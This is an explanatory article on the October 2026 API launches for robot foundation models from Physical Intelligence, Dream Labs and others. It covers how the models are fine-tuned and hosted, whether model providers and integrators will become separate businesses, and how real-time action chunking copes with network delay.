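# Why APIs for robot foundation models matter to the robotics industry

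## Robot foundation models, APIs and the launches of October 2026

A robot foundation model is a large model trained on data from many tasks and robots. Engineers use it as the starting point for controlling a particular robot. In October 2026, two American startups, Physical Intelligence and Dream Labs, opened their newest robot foundation models to outside developers through APIs. These APIs let a customer's software use a model that runs on the provider's computers. Physical Intelligence put applicants on a waitlist, and a third startup, Generalist, was also taking sign-ups.

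On 27 October the Substack robotics newsletter Understanding Robots argued that these waitlists matter more than they seem to, because API access moves robotics towards a market in which some companies supply models and others use them to build working systems.

### How engineers program an industrial robot

A typical industrial robot is an arm that repeats a fixed list of movements. To have it load a machine, an engineer stores the steps in order: move over the tray, go down, close the gripper, go up, move across to the machine, open the gripper. This works as long as every part lies exactly in its programmed position, so engineers also build fixtures, the holders and guides that keep parts in place.

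For about forty years four manufacturers, FANUC, Yaskawa, KUKA and ABB, dominated industrial robotics. Each robot did a single task inside a safety cage, according to Activant Capital, an investment firm, and every new configuration took a full engineering effort. In the 2000s Universal Robots added force sensing and removed the cage so that people could work next to the arm, but someone still had to program each job.

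That person often works for an integrator, a company that combines robots, software and fixtures into a working system for one customer's job. For example, an integrator might buy an arm from KUKA and a gripper from another supplier, then install them on a jam factory's packing line.

Automating a job takes more engineering when the objects vary. Parcels arrive at odd angles, for example, and cables bend differently each time. Lorica (2026) writes in *I changed my mind about world models* that for jobs like these, engineers have to assemble several pieces of software anew for each application: one to find the object in the camera image, one to choose a grip, one to plan the arm's path and one to recover after a miss. Such jobs are common in warehouses, factories and food plants, and remain expensive to automate.

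Machine learning did not at first remove the repetition. In *π0* (2024), the post that introduced its first model, Physical Intelligence noted that developers of language models could draw on a large part of the text on the web. No comparable store of robot data exists. To teach a robot a new skill, the company wrote, a developer had to collect large amounts of data with that robot and for that application. It proposed instead a single model covering many skills and many robots, which would then need only a little data from each new robot.

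### What the model takes in and puts out

Most robot foundation models are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Google announced the first VLA, RT-2, in July 2023. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) follows one of RT-2's tasks from start to finish.

Researchers set a can of Coca-Cola on a counter beside framed photographs of three celebrities and asked the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. The model received that instruction with a picture from the robot's camera and output a row of numbers such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". The robot used 128, 91 and 241 as its gripper's target position, the next three numbers as the gripper's angle, and 217 as how far to open or close it. After the arm moved a few inches, the model received the same instruction with a new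 picture and produced the next row. This cycle might repeat dozens of times.

Google's engineers had taken an existing model that could process images and text and trained it further on more than 130,000 demonstrations, which people recorded by steering 13 robots remotely in three test kitchens over 17 months. They had not written a program for the can or the photographs. Taylor Swift did not appear in any of the robot data, but the model could recognize her face from its earlier training on internet data. The demonstrations had trained it to turn an instruction into a movement. Robot companies adopted the design because part of the knowledge a robot needs no longer has to come from robot data.

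RT-2's largest version needed four AI chips outside the robot and could give only one to three commands a second, according to Williams's *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026). Later models get more movement out of each calculation by predicting an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out before it needs the next one. In late 2025, Physical Intelligence's model took about 100 milliseconds to predict the next 50 steps, according to The Robot Report's *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models* (2025); another layer of software converted these into joint commands for the particular robot, within limits on force and speed. Generalist's newest model keeps 30 seconds of video in memory and produces 100 steps of movement a second, according to the company's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*.

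World action models, a newer family of robot foundation models, learn from video how scenes change and use that to choose actions. Dream Labs sells one.

Neither design has made task data unnecessary. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* surveyed robot capabilities in early 2026 and found that the best results on the harder tasks still came from models that developers had trained further on examples of the task. No method was reliable enough on those tasks for widespread commercial use. The tasks that robots already did commercially, such as warehouse picking, were simpler ones that purpose-built systems handled well.

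### The parts of a model service

The robots that such a model might control differ in embodiment, or physical form, which includes their arms, grippers, joints and cameras. Physical Intelligence's models have run on a two-armed bench-top robot with pincers and on a wheel loader that shovels gravel.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data from one robot or task. The startup Almond wanted its two-armed robot, Axol, to help build more Axols, so it fine-tuned a Physical Intelligence model to remove the rough edges from spacers, small parts that go into the robot. The work took four days of repeated training and testing, according to Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026).

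Inference means running a trained model. With hosted inference, the model runs on the provider's servers. For example, a robot arm in a warehouse sends its camera images over the internet to a data centre, which sends back the arm's next movements. Google ran RT-2 in much the same way, but only for its own robots.

The alternative is open weights, where a company releases the numbers that training adjusts so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Physical Intelligence did this with π0 in February 2025 and later with its successor, π0.5. π0 is free to download, but a team that uses it has to find the computing power, prepare the data and run the training itself. The API handles that work, which is the reason Physical Intelligence gives for offering it.

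Nearly every robot already has an API, but it does a different job from a model API. API Evangelist, which scored 538 robotics and autonomous-systems companies in August 2026, found that almost every product ships with some interface, for example on the robot's controller, though few companies publish theirs openly. A program can use such an interface to move an arm to a certain position, but that position must be specified in advance. With a model API, the customer sends pictures and an instruction, and the model returns the movement.

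Software developers have used AI models through APIs for years. A recipe app that answers questions in plain English can send each question to a language-model company's servers and display the reply, so its developer doesn't have to train a model. Physical Intelligence (2026) drew this comparison in February, eight months before its own launch, and added, "Robotics is not like this, yet."

### Physical Intelligence and Generalist

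Physical Intelligence, which often calls itself PI or π, is a San Francisco company founded in 2024. Its chief executive, Karol Hausman, worked on RT-2 and was one of five roboticists who left Google to start the company. According to *Physical Intelligence*, a page by its investor Emergence Capital, his co-founders include the robot-learning researchers Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine, and Lachy Groom, formerly of the payments company Stripe. By November 2025 the company had raised $1.1 billion and was valued at about $5.6 billion.

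Physical Intelligence (PI) says it aims to build a model that can control any robot to do any task. It supplies the "brain" for existing machines and has no interest in building the robots itself, according to New Atlas' *Physical Intelligence*. Its first such model, π0, came out in October 2024, and π0.7 followed in April 2026. Before the API, companies with robots to deploy worked directly with PI's staff. Now they can also pay PI for the means to train models themselves.

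Generalist was also founded in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026). Its chief executive, Pete Florence, was a senior scientist at Google DeepMind and helped create RT-2, so both companies grew partly out of that project. Andy Zeng is chief scientist, and Andrew Barry, formerly of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, is chief technology officer.

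On 4 June 2026 Generalist announced that it had raised $400 million at a valuation of $2 billion, which includes the new money. Radical Ventures led the round, and two existing shareholders, the chipmaker Nvidia and Jeff Bezos's investment firm Bezos Expeditions, invested again, as Dotson reports in *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence* (2026).

Generalist sells control software for robot arms that other companies make. It buys its arms off the shelf, and Sacra's *Generalist uses off-the-shelf arms* compares this strategy with that of Android, the operating system that runs on many manufacturers' phones. Elite Robots (2026), a Shanghai company that supplies some of the arms, said in July that Generalist had used them to collect data and test GEN-1, the model Generalist released in April. It said the arms had stacked blocks more than 1,800 times and folded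 more than 200 boxes without human intervention. Generalist's *GEN-1* reports success rates above 99% on several simple tasks, after about one hour of robot data for each.

Both firms are therefore model providers, meaning they train robot foundation models and sell access to them. A vertically integrated company, by contrast, builds the robot and the model that controls it, and often runs the deployment too.

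### The launches, July to November 2026

The first of the new services opened in China. On 9 July the robotics company Dexmal (原力灵机) presented Dexmal MaaS ("model as a service") at its developer conference. Customers could call Dexmal's model in the cloud, train it further online and have Dexmal host the customised version. This chronology comes from *具身智能，也到了 API 时刻？* ("Has embodied AI also reached its API moment?"), an article by Li (2026) for the technology outlet GeekPark. On 3 November Dexmal added training methods that use a person's corrections and the robot's own failures, along with guidance on which demonstrations to record.

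Physical Intelligence (PI) announced the beta of its Pi API on 13 October. Developers upload data from a robot, fine-tune a model on computers that PI manages, and run the result through hosted inference. PI had first given early access to a few companies, including Almond, Chef Robotics and Formic, to see whether they could improve their robots without help from its staff. Most of the applications PI showed at the launch, in Japan, Switzerland and the United States, ran from the cloud, and some had trouble with their network connections. Other developers must apply through a waitlist on the company's home page.

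Dream Labs launched six days later, on 19 October, with $90 million in seed funding. *Robot Brains For 75 Cents/Hour?* (Koetsier, 2026) identifies its founders as former Nvidia researchers. The company offered its model, Dream-1, through a public API from the first day, at prices from $3 an hour.

Dream Labs' offer also differs from PI's. According to its *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), a customer can connect a robot that the model has not been trained on and set it to work with no fine-tuning and no demonstrations. This is called zero-shot, which means performing a task or controlling a robot with no training examples of that task or robot. The claim covers many robots with two arms and simple parallel grippers, a much narrower range than PI's examples, which include wheel loaders and kitchen machines. Li notes that Dream Labs also sells fine-tuning for customers whose robots do not perform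 well enough without it.

The timing of Generalist's move is the hardest to establish. In April it gave GEN-1 only to selected early-access partners, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). It was already preparing to serve more customers. In an early 2026 job advertisement, *Software Engineer*, Generalist sought someone to build the APIs that customers and partners would use to reach its systems. By 27 October it had a waitlist for API access, according to Understanding Robots.

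Generalist opened a waitlist for its API without a formal launch. On 3 December 2026, the list of posts on its website had no announcement of an API or a waitlist. The newest model listed was GEN-1.5, from August, and the post about it had no information on customer access. The date sign-ups opened is not known, and Generalist has not published the price, which model applicants would get, or whether they could fine-tune it. The waitlist is evidence that Generalist intends to sell access through an API, whereas outside developers already use services from PI, Dream Labs and Dexmal.

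## The argument that the waitlists matter

Understanding Robots argued that the October sign-up pages marked the start of a split between model providers and integrators, although joining a waitlist doesn't commit anyone to anything.

The idea predates the launches. Interconnects' *A realistic path to robotic foundation models* recalls a term its author had coined years earlier for a robotics industry of horizontal, modular layers, where a company supplies one layer to many customers instead of building everything for a few. Physical Intelligence made a commercial version of the same argument when it opened its beta. It wrote that robotic construction, surgery and warehouse automation each require an entire company, and that the challenges would be insurmountable if every such company also had to solve physical intelligence from scratch.

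### The argument in five premises

The list below reconstructs the steps from an API to a new kind of market. The wording and numbering are not the newsletter's.

1. Developers can adapt one model to many robots and tasks.
2. Outside companies can do the adapting without the provider's engineers.
3. For most of these companies, renting a model is better than building one.
4. Model-making and deployment therefore become separate businesses.
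5. This separation changes the position of robot makers.

Suppose an integrator wins a contract to pack jars at a jam factory. If premise 1 holds, it can start from a model that PI has already trained on other robots and objects. If premise 2 holds, the integrator's own staff can record demonstrations, fine-tune the model and handle problems such as dropped jars, without needing anyone from PI to visit the factory. If premise 3 holds, PI's fees cost the integrator less than its own machine-learning team would. The integrator then has no reason to become a model company and PI has no reason to learn how to pack jars, which is the separation in premise 4. The robot arm's most valuable software also comes from a company other than the arm's manufacturer.

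### Which premises the conclusion needs

The conclusion requires the first three premises. If premise 1 were false, a provider would have to train a new model for each job, and its customers would in effect be buying custom engineering. The evidence on premise 1 is mixed so far. PI's models have run on very different machines, but Epoch AI found that the harder tasks still required further training on task data.

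The October launches are most relevant to premise 2. While PI's staff had to help with each robot, the number of engineers it could send limited how many customers it could take on. The API changes this only if customers can get from a first attempt to a dependable robot by themselves. Almond, a company that builds robots, provides an early example in favour with its four days of work on its spacers.

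Premise 3 can fail in two ways. Robot companies might train their own models, in which case model-making and deployment would never split into separate activities. They might instead download open weights and adapt them. The split would then still happen, but the model provider would collect no rent. Customers who do rent a model still have a good deal to do. In Lorica's view, buying a model is becoming the easy part, and companies have more trouble turning their data into something a model can use.

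Even if all three hold, premise 4 does not necessarily follow, because a provider may decide to run deployments itself and integrators may not want the job. ABI Research, a technology consultancy, reports that systems integrators do not want to manage the complexity of deploying these models, which takes niche product knowledge. Premise 5 matters a great deal to companies that build robots, but nothing else on the list depends on it. The market could divide as the newsletter expects even if robot makers ended up no better or worse off.

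Premises 1 and 4 are also in tension. In Sacra's *Mike Xia, CEO of Anvil Robotics, on humanoid vs. non-humanoid robots*, the interviewer suggests that if one model and one type of robot worked across 80% of the market, a single company could serve it without many "solutions companies" for particular customers. The forecast of a market with integrators therefore assumes a model that is general enough for many companies to share, but unfinished enough that each job still needs someone to collect data, choose a gripper and handle failures. Current models fit that description. If a provider made robots work fully out of the box, integrators would have much less to sell.

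The newsletter's thesis is about a trend, so its premises need to hold only for a growing number of companies. The pool of potential customers is fairly large. Excluding the robotaxi operator Waymo, at least 621 robotics companies raised about $31.8 billion in total in the first half of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *19 robotics companies to watch*. But many of them will not be customers, because they train their own models or sell something that does not need one.

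### What a waitlist shows

A provider that opens a waitlist signals that it is ready to let outsiders test its model. That matters because, until recently, robot-model companies mostly chose their own demonstrations, and outsiders could not easily compare their models. 钛媒体's *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？* ("Has the OpenAI of robotics arrived?"), an October 2026 article on a Chinese business site, points out that an API lets a robot maker give two providers the same data, run both resulting models on the same machine and see which does better. Leading Chinese model companies told the outlet that they were holding back partly for this reason, and partly because they feared customers would use the comparison to push prices down. A company with a weak model would have good reason to keep it closed, so PI's decision to open counts in its favour.

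How much a waitlist matters depends on who gets in. PI asks applicants to explain what they want to do with the model, according to 钛媒体, so it can admit the projects that suit its model best. Dream Labs took a greater risk by opening its API to the public on the first day. Generalist has committed to less than either company, since it can collect names indefinitely before giving outsiders access to a model.

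An API is not much of a technical achievement in itself. Chen Xiangyu, a robotics graduate student who was on the founding team of a Chinese robotics startup, told 钛媒体 that most of the parts, such as the gateway, logging and billing, closely resemble those of a language-model API. Chen thinks the hard part is making a model that still works after a third party has fine-tuned it, and then works again on another robot for another customer. Premises 1 and 2 are that a model can do this, and a sign-up form is not evidence that it can.

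People also join the waitlists for reasons that have little to do with putting robots to work, so a long list doesn't amount to demand. One Chinese researcher who develops robot models told 钛媒体 that he mainly wanted to train PI's model on the same data as his own and measure the difference in performance. Robot makers without their own model wanted to find out how much their hardware could do with a better one. An entrepreneur in Singapore who builds robot applications expected such companies to pay for tests, but thought a continuing fee would be too expensive in many deployments, particularly in China, where the labour robots replace is still relatively cheap. If he is right, a provider could earn money from its API in the first year and lose most of those customers in the second.

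PI's launch post is slightly stronger evidence than a waitlist. It shows work by 14 companies and one hackathon that had early access to the API, and PI reports that they got started quickly and made progress. Most of the evidence is short videos, which show that a robot did a task at least once, but a factory manager would want to know how often it fails, how long it runs before a person has to step in, and whether the customer renewed the contract.

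### A $20 billion valuation and no revenue

On the day Understanding Robots published its post, Bloomberg reported that PI was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion. People familiar with the matter said that PI did not yet have revenue (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). Two existing investors, Avenir and Lux Capital, were in talks to lead the round.

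Investors valued PI at $2.4 billion in November 2024 and at $5.6 billion a year later, according to Sacra's profile of Physical Intelligence. Earlier in 2026 the valuation reached $11.5 billion. These valuations reflect what investors expect robot models to earn one day, so they are poor evidence that anyone is earning that much now.

The API beta was only two weeks old when Bloomberg published, so PI's lack of revenue is weaker evidence about the API than it may seem. It reflects more on the earlier period, when PI spent many months adapting its models to other companies' robots, including commercial machines such as Actor's wheel loader in Utah. If Bloomberg's sources are right, none of that work had yet produced revenue, and PI entered the API business without having shown that customers would pay for its models in any form.

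Bloomberg's sources also said that the beta had increased investors' interest in the round. Launching an API, or opening a waitlist for one, can therefore help a model company attract investors well before the service has many users. This doesn't mean that PI's launch was insincere.

Skild AI, a competitor that also builds models for other companies' robots, said in September that its annual run-rate revenue had passed $100 million. Companies usually calculate that figure by scaling up a recent month or quarter to a full year. Investors valued Skild at $14 billion in January, according to Dina, less than the valuation PI is now seeking. Skild's reported revenue is better evidence than any waitlist that businesses will pay for robot intelligence, though it does not show that they will buy it through an API and adapt the models themselves.

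PI gives a different reason for opening access. It wrote that the more people use its models, the more it learns about how to improve them. The range of jobs a robot might do is too wide for PI to explore alone, so it wants outside companies to try the models on their own tasks and expose the limitations. By this reasoning, the beta can succeed for a while without earning anything, and PI could open it before considering the models finished. Early customers will probably find some of the faults themselves.

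### What followed OpenAI's waitlist in 2020

The obvious precedent is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI first offered through an API in June 2020. GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than its predecessor, and Lee describes it as the first single model that could do a wide variety of tasks, from translation to trivia, without training for each one. Its launch resembled PI's in several ways. OpenAI (2020) invited developers to request access and help explore the model's strengths and limits. A few companies, including Reddit and the study-app maker Quizlet, had already tried the API. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, OpenAI wanted to earn revenue to cover its costs and to see what problems arose in real use. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that the service would begin as a free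 two-month private beta.

OpenAI (2020) announced that it had already received tens of thousands of applications by 22 September 2020. In the same announcement, the company said it was licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products.

Six months later, in March 2021, more than 300 applications were using the model, and it was generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). OpenAI also reported tens of thousands of developers. Even if there were only 20,000, that is about one application for every 65 developers. Some of them presumably worked in teams and others were only experimenting, but the ratio gives an idea of how much sign-ups can outnumber finished products, even when a product can be built on a laptop in a few weeks.

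OpenAI removed the waitlist on 18 November 2021, 17 months after the launch, and credited its progress on safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). Most of the public did not hear of large language models until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In March 2023 OpenAI also began selling the model behind ChatGPT through the API. It had cut the cost of running that model by 90% since December and passed the saving on to developers, according to *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*.

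The precedent supports the newsletter's thesis, since a waitlist for a raw and unreliable model did come before a large market in which thousands of companies built products on rented models. But it is a single case, and people remember it because it worked. The division between model provider and customer was also blurred, because OpenAI's best-known product was its own application and competed with some of the businesses paying for the API. A robotics provider might likewise use its API to learn which jobs are profitable and then take on the best of them itself.

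PI's API will be nine months old in July 2027. At that age, OpenAI's API had 300 applications using it. If PI kept to OpenAI's schedule, it would drop its waitlist in March 2028, but there are several reasons to expect a different pace.

### Where the likeness to robots fails

People in the field disagree about which stage robotics has reached. Lee places its "GPT-3 moment" in July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* ("GEN-1.5 brings important progress"), reports that Generalist compares its own GEN-1.5, from August 2026, with GPT-3. If Lee is right, robotics has been much slower than language software to get from model to API. OpenAI opened its API in the same year that it introduced GPT-3, while PI's came more than three years after RT-2.

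Trying the model is also harder than trying GPT-3 was. A developer could give GPT-3 a new task by typing a few examples into the prompt, and could judge the result within seconds. PI's customers need a robot, a workspace and recorded demonstrations before they can fine-tune the model. GEN-1.5 comes closer to GPT-3's ease of use. According to Li, a person performs a task once with a pair of hand-held grippers, in 3 to 12 seconds, and the model then attempts it with the objects in new positions and no further training. Generalist calls this physical prompting and compares it to reminding the model of something it can almost do already. If customers could use this through an API, many more of them could find out in an afternoon whether a robot was worth pursuing, though they would still need a robot for the test.

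Robot applications also spread differently from software. A million people can use a finished writing assistant without anyone visiting their offices, but a robot that packs jars in one factory has to be bought, installed and tested again in the next, where the jars may be taller and the light worse. OpenAI's early figures don't reflect this kind of work. *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (Tutova, 2026) reports that Skild already has hundreds of robots running in factories, and that its co-founder Abhinav Gupta still expects the "ChatGPT moment" in robotics to arrive one deployment at a time.

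Cheaper computing will probably also help robots less than it helped text applications. The price of GPT-3's successors made up much of the cost of running a simple text application, so a 90% cut could make an unprofitable product profitable. In a robot cell, the customer also pays for the arm, the gripper, the fixtures and the engineer who maintains them, and a cheaper model doesn't reduce those costs.

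Mistakes also matter more in robotics than they did for GPT-3. Early GPT-3 users could tolerate many errors because a person usually read the text before anything happened. A robot's mistake has an immediate physical effect, such as a dropped jar, and in many jobs the line stops until somebody clears it up. OpenAI could therefore drop its waitlist once it had better safeguards against misuse, even though the model was still often wrong. A robotics provider that did the same would admit customers who could run tests but could not yet run a production line.

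## How a robot is trained and run through an API

Suppose PI has admitted the jam-factory integrator to the beta. The integrator has bought a two-armed robot, and its engineers now have to get the robot to move jars from a tray into a cardboard box.

### From demonstrations to a running robot

The engineers begin by recording demonstrations. A person steers the robot's arms through the job while a computer saves the camera images, joint positions and movements the person commanded. The integrator supplies everything at this stage, including the robot, the jars and the operator's time. Physical Intelligence expected most users of the downloadable π0 to need small to medium amounts of this data.

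Poor recordings are the main risk. If the operator keeps fumbling the jars, the model learns to fumble them. The robot's pictures will also stop matching the training data if somebody later knocks a camera out of position. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a robot company that had people check its recordings and used an AI system to flag the noisy ones before training.

Next the engineers upload the recordings to PI, which stores them and runs the software that prepares them for training. The recordings must be in a format this software can read. Dexmal's service, for example, accepts LeRobot v3, a common format for robot data, according to Li. The jam factory's owner may also forbid the upload because the videos show the inside of the building. 钛媒体 reports that many industrial and government customers in China have rules against letting such data leave their premises.

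The engineers then start a fine-tuning run. PI provides the starting model and the computers, and the engineers choose the recordings. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, three PI researchers, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), report that each fine-tuning run of π0.5 for their experiments took about 24 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. In summer 2026 the cloud company Modal charged $3.95 an hour for each H100, according to *dreamzero-yam-molmoact2*, a page about another robot model. At that price, one such run would cost about $760. The models behind the API are newer and may need more or less computing time.

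That isn't a large sum for a company that has just bought a robot, and lack of expertise is probably the greater obstacle for firms that want to do the training themselves. Li guesses that only about a thousand people in China can make real use of the open-source tools for this kind of training. Even a training run that finishes without errors can produce a model that drops jars. A small mistake may put the gripper in a position that no demonstration covered, and the model's next movement may be worse.

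When the run ends, PI makes the fine-tuned model available through a hosted gateway, an internet address that receives requests from the robot's software. Each request contains the camera images, the instruction, and the current position of the arms. The reply is an action chunk.

The program that makes these requests can be very short. PI's competitor Dream Labs publishes a sample that opens a connection with the customer's key, names the model, sends an observation, requests an action and closes the connection. A working robot would keep sending observations and requesting actions for as long as it ran. Simple errors can still do damage. If the engineers swap the left and right wrist cameras, for instance, the model will produce movements for a scene that doesn't exist.

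The robot's own controller carries out the movements. The integrator is solely responsible for this part, since Physical Intelligence (PI) can't deal with physical accidents such as a broken jar. The engineers watch what fails, record more demonstrations of those cases and train again. PI found that its early partners all ended up repeating this process, although their problems were as different as an inside-out garment, an ingredient that fell off a scoop and a part that landed in the wrong position. Almond repeated it for four days.

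PI also plans to keep replacing the models behind the API with newer ones. A better model might save the engineers a round of recording, but they would have to test it on the jars again before running it on the packing line.

### Access and prices

Dream Labs sells a similar service on different terms.

| | Pi API | Dream API |
|---|---|---|
| Access | By application, through a waitlist | Open to the public |
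| Price | Not published | From $3 an hour |
| Fine-tuning | The normal route: the customer uploads data and trains a model | Optional, for customers who need better results |
| Robots | Many kinds, with data from each | Two arms with parallel grippers |

The integrator could therefore connect its robot to the Dream API on the day the robot arrived and see how well it worked, without recording any demonstrations. If the results were poor, the integrator could send Dream Labs some demonstrations and receive a custom model within hours, according to Koetsier.

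Dream Labs can offer this partly because its model, Dream-1, leaves more of the work to the customer's software. As 吕 (2026) explains in *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子* ("Former Nvidia team cracks open robotics' chicken-and-egg problem"), the model outputs where each gripper should go and whether it should open or close, rather than commands for the joints of a particular arm, so the same output can serve many arms. The customer's software has to work out how to bend the elbow and shoulder to get there. The model doesn't plan the arm's whole path either, and can fail when an obstacle is in the way or a joint reaches its limit.

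Koetsier reported on launch day that the Dream API cost as little as 75 cents an hour, but Dream Labs is a better source for its own prices. Using the API for a robot that works eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would cost $6,000 a year at $3 an hour, or $1,500 at 75 cents.

Even the higher figure is cheap for the computing such a model needs. It is less than the $3.95 that Modal charged to rent a single H100 chip for an hour. Dream-1's forerunner, DreamZero, had 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its developers had to optimize it heavily before it could control a robot at seven updates a second, according to *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026). Dream Labs may have made Dream-1 much more efficient, may share each chip among several customers, or may be selling at a loss to attract them.

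PI had not published any prices by 24 October, according to 钛媒体. It is also unclear how quickly PI promises to answer a request, how much downtime it allows, how long a customer can keep an old model after PI releases a new one, and whether PI may train its own models on uploaded data. An integrator could run a trial without knowing these things, but it could hardly quote the jam factory a price for five years of packing.

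### Why the arm cannot wait for each reply

A robot arm controlled by a model may need a new action every 20 milliseconds. If the software requested each action separately from the server, the image would have to reach the data centre, the model would have to run, and the action would have to come back, all within that time. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls this practically unattainable, since the delay includes both the model's computation time and network latency.

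Action chunks reduce the problem because PI's chunks of 50 actions last a full second, according to Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025). At first, PI's robots carried out the actions they had, stopped to wait for the next chunk, and started again. In the version the paper used for comparison, the robot moved for half a second before each stop, so a delay of 200 milliseconds would leave it standing still almost 30% of the time. The human demonstrations had no such pauses, so the model also has to continue from situations that were not in its training data.

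The obvious improvement is to request the next chunk while the arm is still moving, but the new chunk may not fit the old one. If a jar stands between the gripper and the box, the old chunk might take the gripper to the left of the jar, while the new one, which the model calculated from a slightly later picture, might take it to the right. Both plans are good, but if the robot switches between them halfway, the arm jerks sideways. If the software averages the two plans to smooth the change, the gripper goes straight into the jar.

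Black and colleagues solve this with a method called real-time chunking. While the server prepares a new chunk, the robot carries out a few more actions from the old one, which the software can predict. The software fixes the start of the new chunk to those actions and has the model fill in the rest so that the movement continues smoothly. Image generators use the same technique to fill a hole in a photograph so that it matches the surroundings.

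π0.5 produces a chunk by starting with random numbers and refining them in several rounds, five in these experiments. Real-time chunking adds a correction in each round, which pulls the new actions towards the old ones. The pull is strongest on the actions that the robot is certain to carry out. It weakens over the rest of the old chunk and is zero after the old chunk ends. Since all this happens while the model is running, engineers can add it to an existing model without any retraining. It increased the model's calculation time from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

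### How much delay the method allows

Four quantities determine whether a chunk arrives in time:

- f is the control rate, the number of actions that the robot carries out each second.
- H is the chunk length, the number of actions that the model predicts at once.
- d is the delay in steps, the number of actions that the robot carries out between taking a picture and receiving the chunk based on it. For a delay of δ seconds, d is δ × f, rounded down.
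- s is the number of actions that the robot uses from one chunk before it switches to the next. When the delay is steady, the software also sends a new request every s steps.

The software works on one request at a time, and each request takes d steps. Requests start s steps apart, so s must be at least d.

The length of the chunk sets the upper limit on s. When a chunk arrives, its first d actions are already out of date, because the robot was carrying out the old chunk while it waited for the new one. The robot uses the next s actions while it waits for a replacement. It needs d + s actions from a chunk that has only H, so s can be at most H − d. If s were larger, the robot would run out of actions before the next chunk arrived.

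Together these limits give d ≤ s ≤ H − d, the condition Black and colleagues state. The delay therefore can't be longer than half a chunk, because otherwise no value of s would satisfy both limits. This agrees with their simulations, where the chunks had eight actions and the longest delay they could test was four.

Suppose the jam-factory robot carries out 50 actions a second in chunks of 50, and the total delay is 200 milliseconds. Then f = 50, H = 50 and d = 0.2 × 50 = 10, so s can be anything from 10 to 40. The method would work with delays of up to 25 steps, or half a second.

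With a delay of 200 milliseconds, the robot can take longer than 200 milliseconds to react. If a jar tips over just after the camera takes a picture, the model has no information about it until the next request, s steps later. The reply then takes another d steps, so the longest wait is about (s + d) / f seconds. The table shows this wait for three values of s, along with the number of unused actions the robot has left when the next chunk is due.

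| s | Requests a second | Longest wait before the robot can react | Unused actions when the next chunk is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 seconds | 30 (0.6 seconds) |
| 25 | 2 | 0.7 seconds | 15 (0.3 seconds) |
| 40 | 1.25 | 1 second | 0 |

PI used 25 as the minimum in its tests on real robots. A gripper moving at half a metre a second would travel 35 centimetres in the 0.7 seconds before it could respond to a falling jar.

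The first response may also be weak, because the pull towards the old plan fades gradually. With s = 25, the model must keep the first 10 actions of the new chunk, can partly change the next 15 and can freely choose the last 25. The paper's formula puts the pull, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), at about 0.85 for the first action the model can change and 0.19 for the action seven steps later. The robot might therefore take roughly another tenth of a second to change course properly.

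Shortening the gap between requests improves every column of the table except the number of requests. The provider has to run the model five times a second instead of twice, which costs more. The model also has more chances to switch plans. Before real-time chunking, this was the main reason to avoid short gaps. In the simulations, robots using real-time chunking always did better with shorter gaps.

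### What the experiments found

Black and colleagues first tested the method in a physics simulator, on 12 tasks that involved movements such as throwing, catching and balancing. They added random errors to the actions so that a robot could not succeed by following a fixed plan, and they ran 2,048 attempts for each combination of method and delay. Real-time chunking performed best under delays, and its lead over the next-best method grew as the delays got longer. That method generated 64 candidate chunks each time and picked the one that fit best, so it needed much more computing. Averaging chunks did badly even with no delay.

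The researchers then ran π0.5 on real two-armed robots, some of them on mobile bases. The six tasks were lighting a candle with a match, plugging in both ends of an Ethernet cable, making a bed, folding a shirt, folding a pile of mixed laundry and putting dishes in a sink. Without added delay, a reply took about 109 milliseconds on a stationary robot and 139 on a mobile one, and most of that time was the model's computation. The researchers repeated the tests with 100 and 200 milliseconds of added delay. They ran each combination ten times, which came to 480 attempts and 28 hours of robot time.

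With real-time chunking, the robots worked as fast with 200 milliseconds of added delay as with none, even though the total delay on a mobile robot was then about a third of a second. Robots that stopped and waited slowed steadily as the delay increased. Robots that averaged their chunks could not run at all with added delay, because their arms shook so violently that they triggered the protective stop.

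The method also reduced mistakes. Even after the researchers subtracted the pauses from the stop-and-wait robots' times, the robots using real-time chunking completed more of each task early on. The difference was especially clear in the candle-lighting task, where the robot had only one chance to strike the match.

This is good evidence that a model can do delicate work despite a delay of 300 milliseconds. But the extra delay was artificial and nearly constant, and the model ran on a computer in the same building as the robots, on a wired network. The experiments did not include the sudden gaps and lost data of a real internet connection. The researchers also chose tasks in which most objects stay still until the robot touches them.

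Quan Vuong, a co-founder of PI, said on a podcast in April 2026 that a distant data centre runs the model in almost all of the company's own robot evaluations, including making coffee and folding laundry, according to the blog post *The Cloud Ate the Robot* (2026). PI has also developed a version of real-time chunking that it builds into the model during training, and it used this version in its espresso-making demonstration. It is unclear whether API customers get either version automatically or have to write this part of the software themselves.

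### Which jobs tolerate the delay

Carr (2026), in *TWIRL #23*, divides a robot's decisions by how fast they have to be. Ideally, a reflex takes 1 to 10 milliseconds, perceiving a change takes 30 to 100 milliseconds, and working out what to do next can take 1 to 10 seconds. A distant server is fast enough to work out what to do next but much too slow for reflexes.

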